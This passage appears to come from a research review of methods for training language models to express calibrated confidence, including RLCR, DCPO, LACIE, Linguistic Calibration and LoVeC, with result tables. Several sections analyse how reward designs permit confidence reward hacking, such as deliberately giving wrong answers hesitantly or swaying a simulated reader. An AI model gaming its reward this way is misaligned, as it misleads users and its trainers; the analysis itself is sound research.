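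Both analyses assume that every response in a group faces the same outcome. Under RLCR, each response has its own answer, so a group often contains both right and wrong answers. The division then rescales both by the same number, so the argument above no longer applies.

The problem returns in part when a group is unanimous. A model that is right 90% of the time will give eight right answers in a row about 43% of the time. If half of those responses state 0.85 and half 0.95, their RLCR rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01. One wrong answer in the group would raise that to about 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes a difference in confidence count about sixty times as much in the unanimous groups, where the higher confidence always earns the higher reward. For a model that is nearly always wrong, the lower confidence does. This probably pushes confidence somewhat towards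 the extremes, but neither study tests answers of this kind, so the size of the effect is unknown. Damani and colleagues dropped the division in their own RLCR runs, so their good calibration is not evidence about the risk. Rewarding Doubt avoids the problem by using PPO, but would be fully exposed if it used GRPO to compare several confidences for one fixed answer, since they would all share an outcome.

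### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that when a model is overconfident, the update that improves accuracy points away from the one that improves calibration. They assume that right responses carry higher confidence than wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right responses more common, so it raises average confidence when that is already too high.

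The proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but accuracy is rising too. Suppose half the responses are right, and average confidence is 95% for right responses and 85% for wrong ones. Overall average confidence is then 90%, which is 40 points too high. If training makes 60% of the responses right and those two averages stay the same, overall confidence rises to 91%, but the gap shrinks to 31 points. The proof therefore does not establish a general conflict.

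Accuracy losses do occur, however. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also compared RLCR with the correctness-only reward, and across the four studies the results vary widely:

| Study | Model and test | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, math | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, math | 64.2% | 65.3% |
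| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, math | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, math | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, math | 59.5% | 52.1% |

Ma and colleagues' 60.4% is for a model that only had to answer. When they also asked it to state its confidence, its accuracy was 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR's. Compared with that second result, RLCR was less accurate on the two sets of AIME competition problems and more accurate on the other three sets. The seven-point loss on the Llama model is harder to dismiss. If the objective itself created a steep conflict between accuracy and calibration, accuracy should fall sharply in all seven rows, but four show almost no loss. The Llama result therefore probably comes from the particular model and training run.

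Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards reasoning and confidence separately and applies each reward only to its own part of the text. In their tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. Wang and colleagues found that its ECE was lower than RLCR's on math (0.122 against 0.145) but slightly higher out of distribution (0.324 against 0.312).

DCPO's confidence reward is also not a proper scoring rule. It is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the group's success rate and the response's own result. With equal weights and a 70% success rate, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would maximize its average reward by always stating 0.85, the more common target.

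RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's method, extends RLCR by having the model give a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. For a right answer, the reward falls with the squared gap between the two numbers. For a wrong answer, it falls with the square of the confidence in the reasoning. On the Llama model, this recovered 56.7% of the lost accuracy and cut out-of-distribution ECE from 0.28 to 0.19. But the extra terms reward understating confidence. If both have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 40%. Models are overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so part of the gain there may come from this understatement.

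### Agents and sets of answers

The same rewards can also train an agent's confidence in the outcome of a multi-step task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, studied agents on tasks such as finding a product in a simulated web shop. At each step, the agent states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed, and a Brier reward compares this with the final result. On recorded attempts in three environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

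Those figures overstate how well the method works, because a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. In live runs on simulated household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10. The agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara also tried six reward formulas, proper and improper, and they gave similar AUROCs. This is weak evidence against proper scoring, because AUROC does not measure calibration.

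*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to questions with several plausible answers by having the model write several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. With three answers, each penalty has a weight of one third, well below the limit of 1 at which deliberate errors start to increase the reward.

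On a medical diagnosis task, lists of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 for three responses from a single-answer RLCR model. The lists also took less than half as much text. However, the first answer on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

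## How can confidence expressed in ordinary prose be rewarded?

A Brier or log score needs one probability and one outcome, but a paragraph makes several claims and has no single probability to score. A model's paragraph about Tay-Sachs disease, for example, will name a gene, describe what the gene does and mention who tends to carry the mutation. The model may be sure of some of these claims and unsure of others, and it may show this with a percentage, with "I believe", or only through its tone.

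Two methods avoid this problem by giving the text to a reader and scoring what the reader concludes. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) obtains a probability from the reader and applies the log score to it. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) checks only whether a listener would accept the answer, and trains on a ranking of the possible outcomes, which is not a proper scoring rule.

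### Scoring the reader's forecast

Suppose a doctor reads a clinical note written by a model and then judges which condition the patient has. The doctor's judgment is a forecast, perhaps 80% for one condition and 20% for another. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated for a reader if the forecasts that the reader makes from its texts are calibrated. The definition allows the model to express confidence in any wording, but it depends on the reader, since the same text can mislead someone who takes "likely" to mean something stronger than other readers do.

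They also show why such forecasts are useful. A reader may have to choose between acting on the most likely answer and holding back for a fixed penalty. The penalty determines the confidence cutoff above which the reader should act. If the reader's confidence in the top answer is calibrated, no other cutoff does better on average, and the reader can calculate the expected loss in advance.

Training starts from TriviaQA questions with known answers. Another language model turns each question into a request for a paragraph, so "In which classic book does a boy hide in a ship's barrel of apples?" becomes a request to write about that book. Llama 2 7B then writes eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests, and Anthropic's Claude merges the eight into one, adding confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appears. If six of the eight name *Treasure Island*, Claude might give that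 answer a 75% chance in the merged paragraph. Fine-tuning on the merged paragraphs teaches Llama to write hedged text in a single pass.

Reinforcement learning with PPO then trains the model on another 40,000 questions. The reward is the log of the probability that a simulated reader assigns to the true answer after reading the paragraph.

Running Claude as the reader throughout training would be expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate its forecasts. One lists every answer the paragraph offers to the question, and the other assigns a probability to each. Unlisted answers get a probability of zero, which the reward calculation raises to 0.0001 to avoid an infinite penalty.

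Because the second model assigns each answer a probability separately, the probabilities need not add up to 1. A paragraph that led it to give 90% to each of three rival answers would score well whichever of them was right. The reward therefore includes a penalty of λ|1 − S|, where S is the sum of the probabilities. Scaling up an honest forecast so that its probabilities sum to S > 1 raises the log term by ln S, which is less than S − 1, so the penalty exceeds the gain when λ is above 1. Band and colleagues used λ = 5.

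### Why a deliberate error gains nothing

Applying a log score to the model's own answer encourages confidence reward hacking, where the model deliberately answers wrongly and expresses low confidence. Here the score instead depends on the probability given to the true answer to a question that was fixed before the model wrote anything. Deliberately naming the wrong book, even hesitantly, scores badly because it gives the right book no probability.

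Suppose the model's information supports a 75% chance of *Treasure Island* and a 25% chance of one other book. A paragraph that conveys exactly this receives an average reward of 0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25, or about −0.56. A paragraph that leads the reader to some third book receives ln 0.0001, or about −9.2. A model that knew the answer and said so would receive 0. The reward therefore encourages both knowledge and honesty, without a separate reward for correct answers.

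A model also earns credit for mentioning the right answer as a possibility. One test request was about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns (the silencer). A model trained only for correctness wrote confidently about the Maxim machine gun. The model trained on readers' forecasts gave the Maxim gun 50%, and the silencer and the machine gun 25% each. Its top answer was still wrong, but a reader who took the percentages literally would give the silencer a 25% chance, which earns a reward of −1.39.

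### What readers concluded

The table gives accuracy and then ECE for three versions of Llama 2 7B. Accuracy is how often the reader's top answer was right or, for biographies, the share of claims that were right. SciQ contains science exam questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions written by experts.

| Test and reader | Correctness only | Merged paragraphs only | Merged paragraphs, then log score |
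|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| SciQ, simulated | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ, simulated | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies, simulated | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The correctness-only model is a weak baseline because its texts state no confidence. The simulated evaluation therefore assigns them 100% confidence, which makes the model's ECE equal to its error rate. Human readers interpreted the texts almost the same way. The last two columns better show what the log score adds. On TriviaQA with the simulated reader, it lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.108 and raised accuracy by almost four points. But fine-tuning on merged paragraphs had already produced most of the improvement over the correctness-only model.

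Sampling eight paragraphs at test time and having Claude merge them gave an ECE of 0.112 on TriviaQA. The trained model achieved about the same ECE with a single paragraph, which avoids the extra sampling and merging.

On unfamiliar material the errors are much larger, at 21 percentage points on SciQ and 34 on BioASQ. For the biographies, which covered 500 people, Claude split each text into claims, checked them against Wikipedia passages and assigned each a probability, using a list of equivalents for common phrases, such as 0.75 for "likely". The log-score model's higher accuracy on the biographies should be discounted somewhat because, as Band and colleagues note, models trained to hedge make more vague claims, which are easier to get right.

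### LACIE and the listener who accepts or rejects

Many of the confidence statements in Band and colleagues' texts are percentages, which are easy to interpret. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also want to train subtler signals of confidence. They found that models often support an answer with an invented backstory, such as having seen a film in a theater, which can make a wrong answer convincing.

In LACIE, a "speaker" model answers and a "listener" model judges how the answer sounds. Mistral-7B served as both. As speaker, it wrote ten short responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. As listener, it was told to pretend it knew nothing and go by the phrasing alone, but it tended to accept answers it would have given itself, so the researchers masked the answer text. They counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above the median of 0.66.

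Each response then has one of four outcomes, which LACIE ranks as follows:

| Outcome | Rank |
|---|---|
| Right and accepted | Best (tied) |
| Wrong and rejected | Best (tied) |
| Right and rejected | Middle |
| Wrong and accepted | Worst |

Pairing differently ranked responses to the same question gave 13,785 training pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from such pairs without a numerical reward. For each response, let d be the log of its probability under the model in training, minus the log of its probability under the starting model. DPO minimizes

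−ln σ(β(d_preferred − d_rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The responses all exist before training starts, so the model doesn't have to generate new ones as it would under PPO or GRPO.

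### What LACIE's ranking encourages

Some simple algebra, which is not in the LACIE paper, shows how the ranking differs from a proper scoring rule. Let a be the value of the two best outcomes, b the value of a right answer rejected and c the value of a wrong answer accepted, so that a > b > c. If the answer has a chance p of being right, acceptance is better than rejection when pa + (1 − p)c exceeds pb + (1 − p)a, which means

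p > (a − c) / ((a − c) + (a − b)).

Since c is lower than b, this threshold is above 1/2 whatever the exact values. In LACIE's human study, participants saw a scoring scheme of +1 for either of the best outcomes, −0.5 for rejecting a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. That puts the threshold at 2/3.5, or about 57%. (The instructions told them to reject answers less than 50% likely to be right, which is a slightly lower bar.)

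Under the scoring scheme above, the speaker therefore does best by making an answer sound acceptable when its confidence in that answer is above a single threshold, and unacceptable when it is below. The scheme doesn't reward it for making a 60% answer sound different from a 99% one. The penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend have the same limitation.

The tie at the top of the ranking also creates a problem, though this is again an inference from the ranking and not a finding of the paper. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer in hesitant language is sure of the top rank, while an honest attempt risks a lower one. The ranking even prefers a hesitant wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and pairs of this kind make up a fifth of the training data. LACIE is therefore open to confidence reward hacking in principle. DPO probably limits the danger because it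 learns from responses the base model had already written, which were presumably honest attempts. Mistral's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% before training and 60% after.

### LACIE's results

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared LACIE with DPO that simply prefers right answers to wrong ones. AUROC and ECE here describe the listener's probability of accepting each answer:

| Model | Training | AUROC | ECE | Abstained |
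|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.57 | 0.19 | 13.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 9.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 12.2% |
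| Llama 3 70B | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 32.8% |

LACIE most clearly improves discrimination, as expected from training that teaches a model to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. But its advantage over correctness-only training does not always hold. On the chat version of Llama 3 8B, LACIE reached an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.12, compared with 0.71 and 0.11 for correctness-only training.

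The LACIE models often replied that they didn't know, mostly on harder questions, even though none of the training responses was an abstention. Before LACIE training, Mistral had correctly answered 33% of the questions on which the trained version abstained, compared with 62% of the others. But abstaining gave up some right answers, and accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45%.

In the human study, five annotators accepted or rejected answers that Mistral gave before and after LACIE training. After the researchers removed questions whose answers the annotators already knew, about 80 answers per model remained. Annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the model before training and 17 after, while accepting almost the same number of right answers (31 before and 30 after). The study is small, but the drop in accepted wrong answers is large.

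The benefits of LACIE training also transferred to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness, as rated by judge models, rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 after correctness-only training. Informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Replies such as "I don't know" score near zero on informativeness, so the 0.09 drop suggests that extra abstentions explain only about a third of the 0.28 gain in truthfulness.

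Training also changed the model's confident answers, sometimes in unpleasant ways. When the trained model was asked which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in, it added "Duh" after giving the right month and claiming 100% confidence.

### Why LACIE's scores can't be compared with Rewarding Doubt's

Rewarding Doubt compares its method with LACIE on TriviaQA, reporting an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.86 for its own method and 0.12 and 0.72 for LACIE. Bani-Harouni and colleagues copied the LACIE figures from the original paper, where the figures are based on how readily a listener accepted an answer it couldn't see, whereas the Rewarding Doubt figures are based on a number the model wrote.

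A listener's impression can be badly calibrated even if the speaker is well calibrated, and nobody had trained this listener to give accurate probabilities. The ECE calculations also differ, since LACIE's leaves out abstentions and gives every confidence bin equal weight, however few answers the bin contains. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Rewarding Doubt is the better method.

### How much depends on the simulated reader

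Training against a simulated reader can reward wording that sways the simulation but not people. Band and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model and tested with Claude and human readers instead of the small models used in training. They also used Claude to choose which saved version of the model to test, so it was not a fully independent judge.

With human readers, the ECE was 0.116, close to the 0.108 from the simulated reader. But the researchers selected these readers carefully. They tested 117 crowdworkers on examples with unambiguous confidence statements, kept 15, and later dropped five whose judgments had stopped agreeing with Claude's. Even then, the correlation between human and Claude confidence was only 0.63 for the final model. It is less certain how well the method works for ordinary readers, who may interpret "fairly confident" in different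 ways.

LACIE used the same listener for training and for its automatic tests, so the human study is the only check with a different listener. A person may reject a confident answer because it is implausible, but LACIE masked the answer, so its listener could judge only the surrounding words.

### Confidence after every sentence

A later method, *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), uses numbers again, training a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. Tan and colleagues describe it as an extension of log-score training to several sentences.

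A sentence can be partly right, so a fact-checking model gives it a factuality score f between 0 and 1. The reward for confidence c is based on

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c),

averaged over the sentences. For a given sentence this is highest when c equals f, or the average f if the model can't tell how the sentence will be graded.

The model also writes the sentences, so the reward can influence what it says. A half-right sentence earns at most −0.69 at any stated confidence, while a plainly true sentence, or a plainly false one marked 0, can earn 0. Zhang and colleagues add reward terms for informativeness and format, and report that answers kept their length and factual accuracy. Training on factuality alone needs similar protection. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a factuality reward that includes terms for detail and relevance, to stop the model from writing very short responses.

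Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on descriptions of people, places and other subjects from WildHallucinations, a dataset drawn from real chatbot conversations. They used either GRPO with the log score or DPO. Their DPO pairs contain identical sentences with different confidence numbers, so this version gives the model no reason to change its claims. To compare methods fairly, they also had each model rate the same fixed texts. The ECE here is a variant for graded factuality:

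| Method | WildHallucinations ECE | Biographies ECE | PopQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.241 | 0.237 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.152 | 0.258 | 0.259 |
| GRPO with log score | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.062 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.017 |

The untrained model's 0.060 is misleading because its confidence had only a 0.09 correlation with factuality. GRPO raised the correlation to 0.57. When the GRPO model wrote its own text, its ECE was higher on WildHallucinations (0.082) and the biographies (0.111), but slightly lower on PopQA (0.051).

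LUQ, an earlier method that compares several sampled answers, ranked sentences about as well as GRPO on the fixed texts, but its calibration was much worse, with ECEs between 0.21 and 0.30. It also took about twenty times as long as LoVeC.

During GRPO training, a copy of the model checked facts against supplied evidence, because GPT-4o would have cost too much. The model therefore learned to predict this checker's ratings, including any mistakes. The evaluation used GPT-4o instead, so the good results suggest those mistakes did limited harm.

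The log score also gave better calibration than rewards based on the absolute or squared difference between confidence and factuality. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the log score being a proper scoring rule and penalizing confident errors heavily. The squared difference is also a proper scoring rule, so of these two reasons, only the penalty can explain the log score's advantage over it.

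Zhang and colleagues did not compare LoVeC with Linguistic Calibration because they considered confidence phrases unsuited to automated numerical comparison. But Band and colleagues' simulated reader turns such phrases into numbers, so it looks feasible to compare the two methods on the same long answers.
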